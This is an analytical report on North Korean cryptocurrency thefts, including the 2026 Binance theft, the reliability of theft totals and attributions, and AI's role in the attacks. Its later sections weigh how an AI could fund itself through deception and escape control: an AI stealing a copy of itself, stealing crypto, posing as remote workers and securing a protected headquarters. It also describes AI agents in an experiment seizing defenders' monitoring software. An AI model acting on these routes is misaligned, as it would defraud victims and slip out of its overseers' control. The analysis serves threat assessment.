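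Judging by its big thefts, North Korea probably doesn't rely heavily on AI to search code for flaws. The thefts from KelpDAO and Binance in 2026 began when the hackers deceived someone, and the one from Drift probably did too. AI-driven searches may matter more for small thefts, which attract less investigation.

The hackers have also benefited from their victims' use of AI. According to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the Binance engineer who downloaded tampered software in June was trying to install a popular AI coding tool. In October the hackers used Binance's own internal AI tool to reach two more computers. People are eager to install these tools and often give them wide access, so hackers can use them both as bait and as a way into a company's systems.

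### Did AI help the hackers rob Binance?

*North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Claims Journal, reports that some security experts think North Korean hackers now use AI to research targets and deceive employees. They infer this from the complexity and precision of recent attacks. TRM Labs made a similar argument in April, saying that many earlier thefts simply involved stealing private keys, while the latest ones had taken weeks of manipulating complicated blockchain systems.

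TRM Labs made that argument six months before the Binance theft, so it can't be evidence about what happened there. TRM Labs also offered another explanation, that the hackers had begun meeting their targets in person. A team with nearly a decade of practice should be getting better anyway. Constantin (2026) makes clear in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that nobody has confirmed the use of AI, although the headline presents it as fact.

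Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, thought the speed of the theft, and of the transfers to thousands of wallets afterwards, suggested that the hackers were using AI to improve their methods. Roberts found no evidence that AI agents, programs in which a model chooses its own next steps, had directly carried out the attack.

Chainalysis called the automated laundering "never seen before" (van Rooyen, 2026, *Binance hackers using automated laundering 'never seen before'*). Its head of research, Eric Jardine, said the transactions were too frequent for a person to have approved each one. "It had to have been done by a computer," he told Sabin (2026, *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*). He is surely right, but a simple program can send transactions quickly without AI, and it may even be faster than an AI agent, which has to work out what to do next.

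The security company Blockaid may not have held the opposite view, though it is the usual example. The web address of its post about the theft includes the words "hack using advanced AI models Blockaid detects the biggest theft". Without punctuation, this could mean that the hackers used AI models or that Blockaid used its own models to detect the theft. The second reading is at least as natural, since Blockaid sells tools for detecting attacks. The address also gives the loss as $5.5 billion, so the company probably wrote the post before anyone had completed a full count or a forensic investigation. Greig cites Blockaid only for the claim that the launderers were using new, automated methods.

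Elliptic had more specific evidence. Its co-founder, Tom Robinson, told followers on social media that the laundering was "on autopilot", and he thought people were overseeing an automated system, Greig reports. Elliptic's fuller analysis, which Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) summarises, identified three signs of conventional software:

- The transfers came at regular intervals.
- The amounts followed preset values.
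- The system repeated operations that had already failed.

"Nothing we have seen demonstrates an AI agent making decisions," Robinson wrote. The repeated failures are the strongest sign that no agent was, because an agent would probably have noticed the problem and tried something else. An ordinary program could also have matched the speed, which peaked on the Tron blockchain at 1,300 operations an hour, or about one every three seconds.

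His evidence covers only the laundering. The blockchain can't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote the program that sent the transfers, or how the hackers prepared the fake interviews and searched Binance's network. The hackers also destroyed many of their tools and traces as they went. If DTEX's Michael Barnhart is right that TraderTraitor hands stolen coins straight to Chinese launderers, the program may not have been North Korean.

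Binance, which had the best view of the break-in, mentions AI only once in its list of the hackers' techniques, in reference to an internal AI tool they compromised. The hackers probably used AI at some point in their five months of work, since Google had already caught TraderTraitor using it. There is no public evidence that they needed it to succeed.

### Skill, volume and success

AI could let less skilled people do the work, let each person approach more targets, or make each approach more likely to succeed. The evidence for these effects is very uneven.

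| Possible effect | IT workers | Thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Less skill needed | Good evidence from Anthropic's account of workers who relied on Claude | Little evidence, since the main teams were already skilled |
| More approaches per person | Suggestive evidence from a rise in applications | Plausible, but nobody has published a count |
| More success per approach | No reliable evidence | No reliable evidence |

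Pindrop's chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, told Sabin that North Koreans made 1 in 343 job applications to the company's customers in 2025 and 1 in 47 in 2026, a more than sevenfold increase in their share. Pindrop sells tools for detecting fake voices and video. Balasubramaniyan attributes the growth of the scheme to cheap AI tools for video and audio.

Honest applicants also use AI to send more applications, so a general increase wouldn't by itself raise the North Korean share. But Pindrop may have got better at spotting North Koreans, or gained customers that North Koreans target heavily. It could also be mistaking other dishonest applicants for North Koreans. The rise might also come from more people applying, including freelancers whom the workers pay to send out applications.

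More applications also don't necessarily mean more jobs. CrowdStrike's monthly count of the workers' operations rose by only a little over a third in the year to March 2026. The two companies have different customers and count different things, so their increases can't be compared precisely. But if both are roughly right, each application may now be less likely to succeed, perhaps because employers have become more suspicious. In that case, AI would be helping the workers mainly by letting them send enough applications to make up for more rejections.

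The available numbers on thefts mostly describe criminals in general. Binance reports that scams using AI each take 4.5 times as much money as other scams. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because bigger and better-funded gangs may be more likely to use AI. TRM Labs scores the use of AI across all cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024, according to Faridi (2026), in *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime*. The score measures how widely criminals use AI and is only weak evidence of how much more they steal.

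Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that cryptocurrency companies suffer three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Zhao has an interest in presenting the theft as part of an industry-wide problem, and a count of hacks can't show what caused them.

The average reported loss per theft rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, according to Chainalysis figures reported by Greig. The Binance theft alone was 34 times the 2026 average, so if the average includes it, that theft may account for much of the rise.

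### The large thefts came first

North Korean hackers had robbed Bangladesh Bank and Ronin before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Prosecutors in Ohio say the IT worker scheme they uncovered began in 2019. The fake job offer behind the Ronin theft closely resembles the one that deceived Binance's engineer more than four years later.

AI therefore can't have been necessary for either the thefts or the fake IT work. It could still explain some of the growth since 2022, but the amount stolen in a large theft depends mostly on how much money the thieves can reach through the person they deceive. A better-written message might have made Binance's engineer more likely to reply, but the exchange's hot wallets would have held the same amount.

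AI probably explains more about how the IT workers operate now, because most of their work is writing and programming. But their earnings haven't clearly grown with the technology. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated that these earnings fell modestly from 2023 to 2024, while chatbots were spreading quickly. The team's estimates are rough, and the tools have improved greatly since then, so a rise in 2025 or 2026 is quite possible.

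### What the AI companies have done

Anthropic banned the accounts it found, passed information to the authorities and improved its tools for linking accounts that share warning signs. It also said its automated systems had blocked a North Korean team known for fake job interviews before the team could send any requests. OpenAI and Google closed accounts too, and Google used what it learned to make Gemini harder to misuse. Microsoft suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that the workers had created.

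Refusing harmful requests works better against hackers than against IT workers. A request for code to steal cryptocurrency is suspicious in itself, while a worker who asks for help fixing a web page looks like any other programmer. AI companies therefore have to judge workers by their accounts, for example by whether one user is applying for jobs under several names. Because the workers have many identities, a banned worker can come back under another one.

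Bans also work only on models that a company runs itself. Roberts mentions reports that criminal groups are collecting data on hacks like the one at Binance to train their own models for cybercrime. If they succeed, no AI company will be able to see their requests or close their accounts.

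## How large is the total take, and how reliable are the figures?

North Korea has stolen about $14.4 billion in cryptocurrency since 2016, based on figures from Chainalysis. More than half of that was stolen in 2026, mostly from Binance. Other investigators report lower totals but largely agree on the biggest thefts, which make up most of the money. The smaller thefts are much less certain. All the totals are well above the amount North Korea can spend.

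### Two totals that start in different years

In a December 2025 report that Asia Times republished, Chainalysis put North Korea's thefts at $2.02 billion for 2025 and at least $6.75 billion in all. Ten months later, Chainalysis put the total at $13.24 billion, according to 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026). The Binance theft, which Chainalysis valued at about $6.4 billion, seems to account for nearly all of the $6.49 billion increase, even though Drift, KelpDAO and Bitget had already lost a combined $960 million or so earlier in 2026.

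The increase looks too small because the $6.75 billion covers thefts since 2016, while the $13.24 billion leaves out everything before 2021. The table puts both figures on the same basis.

| Year | Stolen | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2 million | 1 |
| 2017 | $29 million | 4 |
| 2018 | $522 million | 10 |
| 2019 | $271 million | 9 |
| 2020 | $300 million | 5 |
| 2021 | $506 million | 11 |
| 2022 | $1.10 billion | 14 |
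| 2023 | $661 million | 20 |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | 47 |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | About 12 |
| Total to the end of 2025 | $6.75 billion | |
| 2026, to 29 October | About $7.61 billion | About 41 |
| Total since 2016 | About $14.4 billion | |

ThaiCERT's *North Korean hackers stole over $1.34 billion worth of cryptocurrency in 2024* gives the amount for 2022, and Economy Middle East gives the figures for 2023 and 2024. The number of attacks in 2025 follows from Chainalysis's statement that known attacks fell by 74 percent. The amount for 2026 is the $13.24 billion minus the amounts for 2021 to 2025.

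品傳媒 points out that reports of the new total don't specify whether it includes the Binance theft, which happened on the last day the total covers. It almost certainly does, because North Korea's other known thefts in 2026 add up to far less than $7.6 billion.

Some news reports have mixed up these figures. The Record said the $6.75 billion had been stolen since 2022, but thefts from 2022 to 2025 add up to only $5.12 billion. The Block's *North Korean crypto hacks escalate in record year of theft and laundering* said North Korea stole more than $2.17 billion in the first half of 2025, more than Chainalysis later reported for the whole year. The Block probably used the total for all thieves worldwide.

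Chainalysis also later cut its initial estimates of North Korea's thefts, $1.65 billion for 2022 and $1 billion for 2023, by about a third each. It calls its cumulative total a lower bound, but estimates that have fallen that far can't all have been lower bounds. Its last annual report came out on 18 December 2025, so the next one may soon change the figures for 2026.

### One theft can decide the year

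Since 2022 the yearly total has depended mainly on whether the hackers pulled off one enormous theft.

| Year | Total | Largest theft | Its share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.10 billion | Ronin, $0.62 billion | 57% | $0.48 billion |
| 2023 | $0.66 billion | Poloniex, $0.13 billion | 20% | $0.53 billion |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $0.31 billion | 23% | $1.03 billion |
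| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion | 74% | $0.52 billion |
| 2026, to 29 October | $7.61 billion | Binance, $6.4 billion | 84% | $1.21 billion |

The total was about seven times as large in 2026 as in 2022, while the figure in the last column grew two and a half times. North Korea seems able to count on roughly half a billion to a billion dollars a year from ordinary thefts, plus an occasional windfall.

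Very large thefts make the averages misleading. The average North Korean theft grew from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026, according to Chainalysis figures reported by 이 (2026) in *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정*. Dividing the $7.61 billion total by the 2026 average gives 41 attacks. Without the Binance theft, the other 40 total about $1.21 billion, or $30 million each, which is less than the 2021 average, so the Binance theft accounts for the entire increase.

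Binance also accounts for most of the rise in North Korea's share of cryptocurrency theft worldwide. Chainalysis puts that share at nearly 89 percent for 2026. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) gives 59 percent for 2025. Without Binance, the 2026 share would be about 56 percent.

Forecasts are even less reliable. TRM Labs counted $643 million in North Korean thefts for the first half of 2026, according to RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*. About 90 percent of that came from Drift and KelpDAO, two thefts less than three weeks apart. Bitget brought the total to a little over $1 billion. Projecting the year's total from that figure on 28 October would have given about $1.25 billion, but the actual total a day later was about six times that.

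Chainalysis suggests that the hackers attack less often after a very large theft, while they launder the money. If so, there might be fewer attacks in 2027. But the evidence is mostly that known attacks fell after the Bybit theft in 2025, and other investigators counted far more attacks that year than Chainalysis did.

### Four ways of counting

| Who counted | Period | Total | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
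| Chainalysis | 2016 to October 2026 | About $14.4 billion | About 170 |
| TRM Labs | 2017 to October 2026 | $12.8 billion | 100 |
| Taylor Monahan | 2016 to early 2026 | $6.75 billion | 263 |
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | 2024 and most of 2025 | $2.8 billion | Not given |

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes $7.4 billion of its total to 2026, within 3 percent of the Chainalysis figure. The two firms differ much more on earlier years, for which TRM Labs counts $5.4 billion and Chainalysis $6.75 billion. Recent totals are close because a few famous thefts dominate them. According to TRM Labs, five thefts (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) make up $9.1 billion, or 71 percent of its total, and the other 95 average about $39 million each.

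Monahan's total of $6.75 billion comes from the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* by the security company CertiK. Chainalysis gives the same total through the end of 2025, but the match is probably a coincidence because Monahan's figure runs into 2026. CertiK estimates that North Korea stole $621 million in the first months of 2026. Without that amount, Monahan's total through 2025 would be about $6.1 billion.

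Monahan counts many thefts from individuals, company founders and small projects that the larger totals leave out. Including them raises the number of attacks much more than the amount stolen. For 2025, CertiK counted 79 North Korean thefts worth $2.06 billion, while Chainalysis counted about 12 worth $2.02 billion. CertiK's figures give little reason to think the hackers slowed down after the Bybit theft. The hackers may only have carried out fewer thefts large enough for Chainalysis to count.

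A single disputed theft can change the total more than dozens of small ones. CertiK's report lists the $530 million theft from the Japanese exchange Coincheck in 2018 among North Korea's early operations. Chainalysis can't have counted that theft, because its total for all of 2018 is $522 million. Adding it would roughly double the year's figure.

All these totals also value the coins at the time of theft, so stealing the same number of coins adds more to the total in a year when prices are high.

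### How investigators connect a theft to North Korea

Private companies link thefts to one another by tracing the stolen coins and comparing the hackers' tools and habits. The evidence connecting the thefts to the North Korean state comes mostly from government intelligence.

品傳媒 describes the coin movements that led Chainalysis to blame North Korea for the Binance theft. The thieves mixed Binance's coins with coins from the September theft at Bitget, which investigators had also blamed on North Korea. They sent money in loops back to addresses they had used before. Many addresses received exactly one TRX, the currency of the Tron blockchain, before larger sums arrived.

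Coins mixed in a shared wallet are stronger evidence than a similar method of attack, because whoever spends them must control the wallet's private key. The direction of the payments also matters, because an impostor could make a theft look North Korean by sending coins to one of the North Korean addresses that the FBI has published. Sending coins out of such an address would be much harder.

Even so, the link between Binance and Bitget is only as reliable as the attribution of the Bitget theft, and any error there carries over to Binance. The shared wallets may also belong to launderers who work for other thieves, in which case the mixed coins could come from different thieves who used the same launderer.

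Chainalysis also reports that a little over 60 percent of the money North Korea steals moves in transfers of less than $500,000, while other thieves send more than 60 percent of theirs in transfers of $1 million to over $10 million. North Korea's launderers usually take about 45 days to launder stolen funds. Chainalysis acknowledges that its method can miss sales for cash and private keys handed directly from one person to another.

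These patterns come from thefts that investigators had already attributed to North Korea, so the reasoning may be circular. If analysts treat small transfers as a sign of North Korean involvement, they will tend to find the North Korean thefts that used small transfers and miss those that used large ones.

The hackers' working hours are weaker evidence. According to CertiK's report, they typically start at midnight UTC and work at least 15 hours a day, six days a week. Midnight UTC is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang, but also in Seoul and Tokyo. Hackers can also work the same hours as a victim, as the Bybit thieves did.

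### Where attributions have gone wrong

Experts disagree about which country was behind the $55 million theft from the Turkish exchange BTCTurk in 2024. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team blames North Korea, though its report is inconsistent about which group was responsible. Protos' *CHART* (2025) reports Monahan's view that the 2024 theft was tied to Russia and that North Korea robbed BTCTurk in a separate attack in 2025.

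Monahan also disputes the team's attribution of thefts from SwissBorg, Zoth, PrismaFi and UwU Lend, although the team said it had included only thefts it could attribute "with a high degree of certainty". UwU Lend lost $19.3 million. The UwU Lend and BTCTurk losses together make up less than 3 percent of the team's $2.8 billion. If Monahan is right about both, correcting the errors would hardly change the total, but they would cast doubt on the team's attribution of smaller thefts.

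Chainalysis and Mandiant helped the team with its analysis, so similar figures from the team and Chainalysis are partly based on the same work.

Investigators can also misidentify the method of a theft even when they correctly attribute it to North Korea. In its December 2025 report, Chainalysis said that planting IT workers inside cryptocurrency companies was one of North Korea's main ways of gaining access and had probably contributed to that year's record thefts. But nearly three-quarters of the money stolen that year came from Bybit, where the thieves got in by deceiving a developer at Safe. In another case, investigators at first mistook outside hackers for insiders.

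North Korea has probably also committed thefts that nobody has attributed to it. Some errors therefore raise the totals for small thefts and others lower them, and it is unclear whether those totals are too high or too low.

### Could an AI imitate North Korean hackers?

If investigators identify hackers by their methods, an impostor who copies those methods could mislead them. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this in *Synthetic APTs* (2026). An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled hacking group that usually works for a state.

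The researchers set up agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five such groups: three from Russia, one from China and the Lazarus Group. They took each group's methods from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups known to use them. The agents attacked two practice networks, one built like a company's and one like a military organisation's, while other AI agents defended them. Each defender had a 30-minute head start, and each experiment lasted about six hours.

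The agents broke into the company network in all 10 attempts but never took over the military network, also in 10 attempts. In the successful attacks, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques they used were in the catalogue's entry for the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and that AI makes techniques a less reliable way to identify attackers.

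The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the researchers wrote the agents' instructions from the same catalogue entries they used to score the agents. A high match therefore partly shows that the agents followed instructions. It also doesn't show that the techniques were unique to the right group, since many groups steal passwords and move from one computer to the next. An agent imitating Lazarus might also have matched a Russian group fairly well.

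In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control the network. None of the five groups' profiles included this tactic. If real hackers start using the same AI models, their attacks may come to resemble one another. That seems a more likely problem for investigators than deliberate imitation, because it requires no intent to deceive.

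The Lazarus profile was already imprecise, since the name covers several distinct North Korean teams. The experiment also left out the evidence that matters most in cryptocurrency thefts, because the agents had no stolen coins to launder, had no history of earlier wallets, and didn't spend months deceiving an employee. The results are a good reason to give little weight to claims that a theft "looks like" TraderTraitor, but they don't weaken the evidence that coins from Binance and Bitget ended up in the same wallets.

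### The counters also sell protection

Most publishers of these figures have a commercial interest in the subject. Garcia says Chainalysis helps government agencies seize illicit money and cryptocurrency companies comply with the law. The company's December 2025 report includes a case study in which its product Hexagate detected suspicious activity 18 hours before an attempted $13 million theft. TRM Labs sells similar tracing tools, and CertiK checks cryptocurrency companies' security. Several of the researchers behind *Synthetic APTs* work for security companies, including the one that makes the agents they tested.

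A frightening total helps these companies find customers, but they would find it hard to exaggerate the largest thefts by much. A public ledger records the transfers out of the victim's wallets, several competitors count the stolen coins, and the victim usually confirms the loss. The companies have more room for judgement about who was responsible, especially for small thefts that few others investigate. They also have a reason to be careful, because exchanges rely partly on their work when blocking customers' money, as do governments when going to court.

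The explanations published with the figures, such as claims about new tactics, warrant more caution than the figures because they are harder to check and often describe a problem that the company's product addresses.

### What the money means for North Korea

Comparing these thefts with North Korea's economy requires the net take as well as the gross. The table uses the freezes and the 10 to 20 percent discount estimated earlier for Bybit and Binance. It applies the same discount to the other thefts and assumes that nobody froze any of that money, so the net figures are somewhat too high. It also assumes that North Korea's annual economic output is about $38 billion.

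| | 2025 gross | 2025 net | 2026 gross | 2026 net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $2.0 billion | $1.6–1.8 billion | $7.6 billion | $3.7–4.2 billion |
| Compared with annual output | 5% | 4–5% | 20% | 10–11% |
| Share of foreign currency income | 46% | 40–43% | 76% | 61–64% |
| Per member of the cyber force | $240,000 | $190,000–210,000 | $910,000 | $440,000–500,000 |

The third row is based on the monitoring team's estimate that theft brought in about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024. If the team's figure of $1.19 billion for theft was a third of the total, the country earned about $2.4 billion from everything else. The table uses the same amount for 2025 and 2026, a doubtful assumption because arms sales to Russia may have changed a great deal.

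The net figure for 2026 could also be too high. The day after the Binance theft, TRM Labs said that companies had frozen nearly $2.7 billion and that the attacker still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze. This leaves about $1.3 billion of the $6.36 billion unexplained. The thieves may already have passed some of it on, and they lost some by selling in a hurry. According to Chainalysis, they turned $325 million in stablecoins into $285 million in ether in roughly the first 20 minutes of swapping, a loss of 12 percent. If North Korea gets nothing for the unexplained money, its net take for 2026 falls to roughly $3 billion.

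Even so, the thefts are large compared with the $800 million that Japan's ambassador expected the 2017 textile ban to cost North Korea. The hackers stole an average of $1.28 billion a year from 2022 to 2025, before the Binance theft, or just over $1 billion a year after a 20 percent discount.

The last row uses the common estimate of 8,400 people in North Korea's cyber force. CertiK's report cites a US Army estimate of about 7,000, which would raise each figure by a fifth. In 2025 the gross amount per person was about twice the $120,000 a year that an average IT worker brings in. But the cyber force includes spies and perhaps the IT workers. The people who rob exchanges are a small part of it, so each of them brings in far more than the per-person figure, though nobody outside North Korea knows how many of them there are.

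It is harder to say how much of the weapons programme the thefts pay for. CertiK's report says intelligence assessments confirm a direct connection between cryptocurrency theft and missile tests, but gives no amount. North Korea doesn't publish a credible weapons budget, and money is interchangeable. If the state spends stolen money on fuel and its earnings from Russia on missile parts, the theft has still helped pay for the missiles.

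Cryptocurrency theft's share of foreign currency income is a more useful measure, because North Korea can't buy imported parts with won. A UN panel once estimated that share at half, while the monitoring team put it at a third for 2024. The lower share doesn't mean the hackers stole less, since Chainalysis's total for 2024 was twice its total for 2023 and North Korea was also earning more from arms sales.

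## What does the case show about an AI funding itself through deception?

North Korea's record makes it plausible that an AI could raise large sums by deceiving a few people, even if it could never persuade most people. The record is much weaker evidence that an AI could do this alone, because North Korea's hackers have a government to shelter them, brokers to sell the stolen coins and about ten years of practice. Even with those advantages, freezes cut off nearly half of the Binance money.

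An AI that needed only money and access might only have to fool one engineer. Some people who worry about losing control of AI imagine it talking its way to power, and one answer is that persuasion may have a limit, because most people don't change their minds very far, however clever the speaker. That answer doesn't cover an AI that has no need to persuade most people.

### Changing many minds and fooling one

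*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for such a ceiling. In an experiment with 3,160 people, some participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

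One percentage point is ten people in a thousand, which is a small effect in a policy debate. A thief could do very well with ten people in a thousand. If each approach has the same chance *p* of working, and the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* approaches works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each approach had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 44 percent in 57 approaches (the number of threats Binance says it stopped in 2026) and 95 percent in 300. Real approaches aren't independent, because a company that catches one fake recruiter can warn its staff about the next. But Greig reports that the attempts on Binance also included tampered browser extensions, fake video-call software and malware disguised as developer tools, which a warning about recruiters wouldn't have covered.

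The victims also didn't have to change their opinions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The Binance engineer already wanted a new job and was wrong only about who was offering one. Evidence that people resist political arguments is therefore a poor guide to whether they can spot a fake employer.

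### What writers on AI have imagined

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He assumes they would cooperate against us and asks only whether they could win. They could earn money, rent servers by posing as ordinary customers, and recruit human helpers through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later.

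Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a more detailed story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to SuperSummary's study guide. An AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that built it. It then gains access to 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing power. Later it earns wages by posing as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video in interviews. Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustrations and predict only the ending, in which humanity loses.

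Other writers have also discussed how AI might make money through cryptocurrency crime. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that someone has given some coins and told to increase them. The agent launches a pyramid scheme on a blockchain, where investigators might struggle to dismantle it. Levine (2025), in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, joked that if people asked a superintelligent AI how to make money, "steal everyone's crypto" would be a great answer.

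Sable's thefts and freelance jobs closely resemble what North Korea already does. Yet neither the Cold Takes essay nor SuperSummary's account of the book mentions North Korea. The argument below is an inference from the thefts and the fake jobs, and these writers shouldn't get the credit or the blame for it:

1. Deceiving a few people can yield large sums or valuable access, even for someone who can't persuade most people.
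2. An AI could do the deceiving and the technical work that follows.
3. It could hold on to enough of the money, and spend it.
4. It could carry on after people found out.
5. The money would buy enough computing power or human help to make the AI much harder to control.

The argument is about whether an AI could fund itself through deception, not whether it would want to. It also depends on every premise being true. For example, an AI that could steal a billion dollars but never spend it would harm the exchanges it stole from but pose little further threat.

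### Is deceiving a few people enough?

This is the premise that North Korea's record supports best. The thieves got into Ronin through one engineer's mistake, into Binance through another engineer's, and into Bybit through a single developer at Safe. None of these thefts required changing public opinion or getting anyone powerful to cooperate.

The fake interview was not enough by itself, though. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, called the theft a "months-long campaign" that did not come from "one mistake or one breach", Greig reports. Teng had a reason to say so, since it makes Binance look less careless, but the details support him. After the interview, the hackers still had to exploit several weaknesses in Binance's systems. Reuters cites a person familiar with the theft as saying that only a limited number of Binance engineers have direct access to its wallets, so the hackers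 also had to get close to the right people.

So the deception also requires technical skill and a weakness to exploit. The premise still largely holds, because one success can pay for many failures.

### Could an AI do the work?

The persuasion studies give some reason to think that an AI could handle the conversations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems beat championship debaters and professional canvassers at changing minds, even when the experts picked their own issues, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI raised nearly three times as much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising company.

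Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from producing more information, faster. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Speed should help an AI that writes to hundreds of engineers, but it should help less in a job interview, where the two sides take turns talking. An AI might therefore be about as good at a fake interview as a skilled person. That would be enough, since North Korea uses people to conduct its fake interviews.

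Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use a superhuman persuader, the effects should be visible outside the laboratory, and finds no evidence that they are. This is a fair objection to claims about elections but a weaker one to claims about fraud, because fraudsters try to hide both the deception and the tool, and a victim deceived over text may never learn who or what wrote the messages.

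The technical half looks easier to test. The AI agents that Balassone and colleagues tested always broke into the practice company network but never into the military one. Exchanges with billions in their wallets probably have better defenses than the practice company did. The practice networks also had no people for the agents to deceive first.

Sceptics think AI is bad at the kind of work a long deception involves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They tested whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Robbing an exchange has elements of both kinds of task. Nobody can score a friendly Telegram chat precisely, but the arrival of the coins is a very clear sign of success.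 An AI could also try many companies and drop the ones where it was making no progress.

Some of North Korea's methods require someone to be physically present, such as meeting Drift's contributors at conferences, which software could not have done. But North Korea relied on outsiders for that too, and some of them may not have known whom they were working for. An AI with some money might be able to hire such people as well.

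### What an AI would have, and what it would lack

Whether an AI could match the whole operation depends on more than skill. The table lists the main advantages that an AI and North Korea each have, with the best counterargument to each.

| Advantage | Who has it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from arrest | North Korea, whose hackers live under a friendly government | Police can't arrest software, and an AI could keep copies in several countries |
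| Thousands of staff | North Korea | An AI could run many copies of itself |
| Launderers and facilitators | North Korea, after years of paying them | Many of them already work for clients they can't identify |
| Experience | North Korea | An AI could study public accounts of past thefts |
| Parallel work | An AI, which could hold hundreds of conversations at once | Copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so catching one could expose the rest |
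| Languages | An AI | North Korea's workers already use chatbots to write English |
| Speed | An AI | North Korea's launderers already use fast automated programs, and the hackers spent months waiting on purpose |

An AI trying to support itself through deception would have to compete with people who use the same models. A North Korean team with a good chatbot gets most of the benefit of fluent English and quick research, and it also has a government, brokers and experience. An independent AI would need some skill that its competitors couldn't rent. It might have one if it were much more capable than the models on sale, or if criminals could use those models only with their safeguards in place.

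Protection is the largest difference between North Korea and an AI. US prosecutors have charged North Korean hackers but can't reach them. An AI would have to run on computers in somebody's building, and the owner could shut them off. The Cold Takes essay says hostile AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", a property where they could safely keep servers. Human allies could rent or own it for them. If the AIs had enough weapons and allies, governments might be as reluctant to attack the headquarters as they are to attack many small countries.

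That comparison fits North Korea well, but it also shows how the two cases differ. North Korea had its territory and its army for more than half a century before it stole any cryptocurrency. An AI would need the money to get the safe place, but would already need somewhere fairly safe to run while it stole the money. It isn't impossible to build up both together from a small start, as criminal gangs sometimes do, but North Korea isn't an example of this.

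### Could it keep the money and spend it?

An AI would face the same kind of freezes that cost the Binance thieves about $2.85 billion. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* describes a pyramid scheme run by an AI agent and argues that it would be hard to stop because, if the agent also runs on a decentralised network, there may be no clear way to confiscate its funds. That is roughly right for bitcoin and ether but mostly wrong for dollar tokens, because the issuer can freeze a balance without knowing whether a person, a state or a program holds the key.

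An AI with ether would then need someone to convert it into dollars, or a seller willing to accept ether. If a broker paid cash in person, the AI would need a human to collect it, and that person could keep the money. North Korea already has this problem with helpers, such as the one in Japan who kept most of the money. A state can stop giving work to a dishonest helper, and people may also fear what else it will do. An AI could at least stop giving the helper work, and it could spread the risk by using many small helpers, as the IT workers do.

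An AI might also find helpers who know it is an AI. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* describes Truth Terminal, a semi-autonomous bot on the social network X. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked it about its goals and its need for money, then gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. He knew he was talking to a bot, so nobody had to deceive him. But the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, approved its posts and decided whom it talked to. The grant shows that one rich and curious person may give money to an AI's account, but it isn't evidence that an AI can manage the account by itself.

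Working for wages avoids some of these difficulties, because employers send the money willingly and nobody freezes it as stolen property. A disguised AI might also do the job well enough to keep it. It would still need facilitators to supply a name and a bank account, but some facilitators don't know who their client is. For an AI without a state, North Korea's fake IT work seems easier to copy than its cybertheft, though each payment is far smaller.

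### Would exposure stop it?

Exposing North Korea's methods hasn't stopped it from using them. Less than two years after the FBI described the fake programming test sent to the Ginco employee, almost the same trick worked at Binance. Public warnings reach companies and security staff, but the hackers need only one person who missed the warning or didn't think it applied to a job they wanted.

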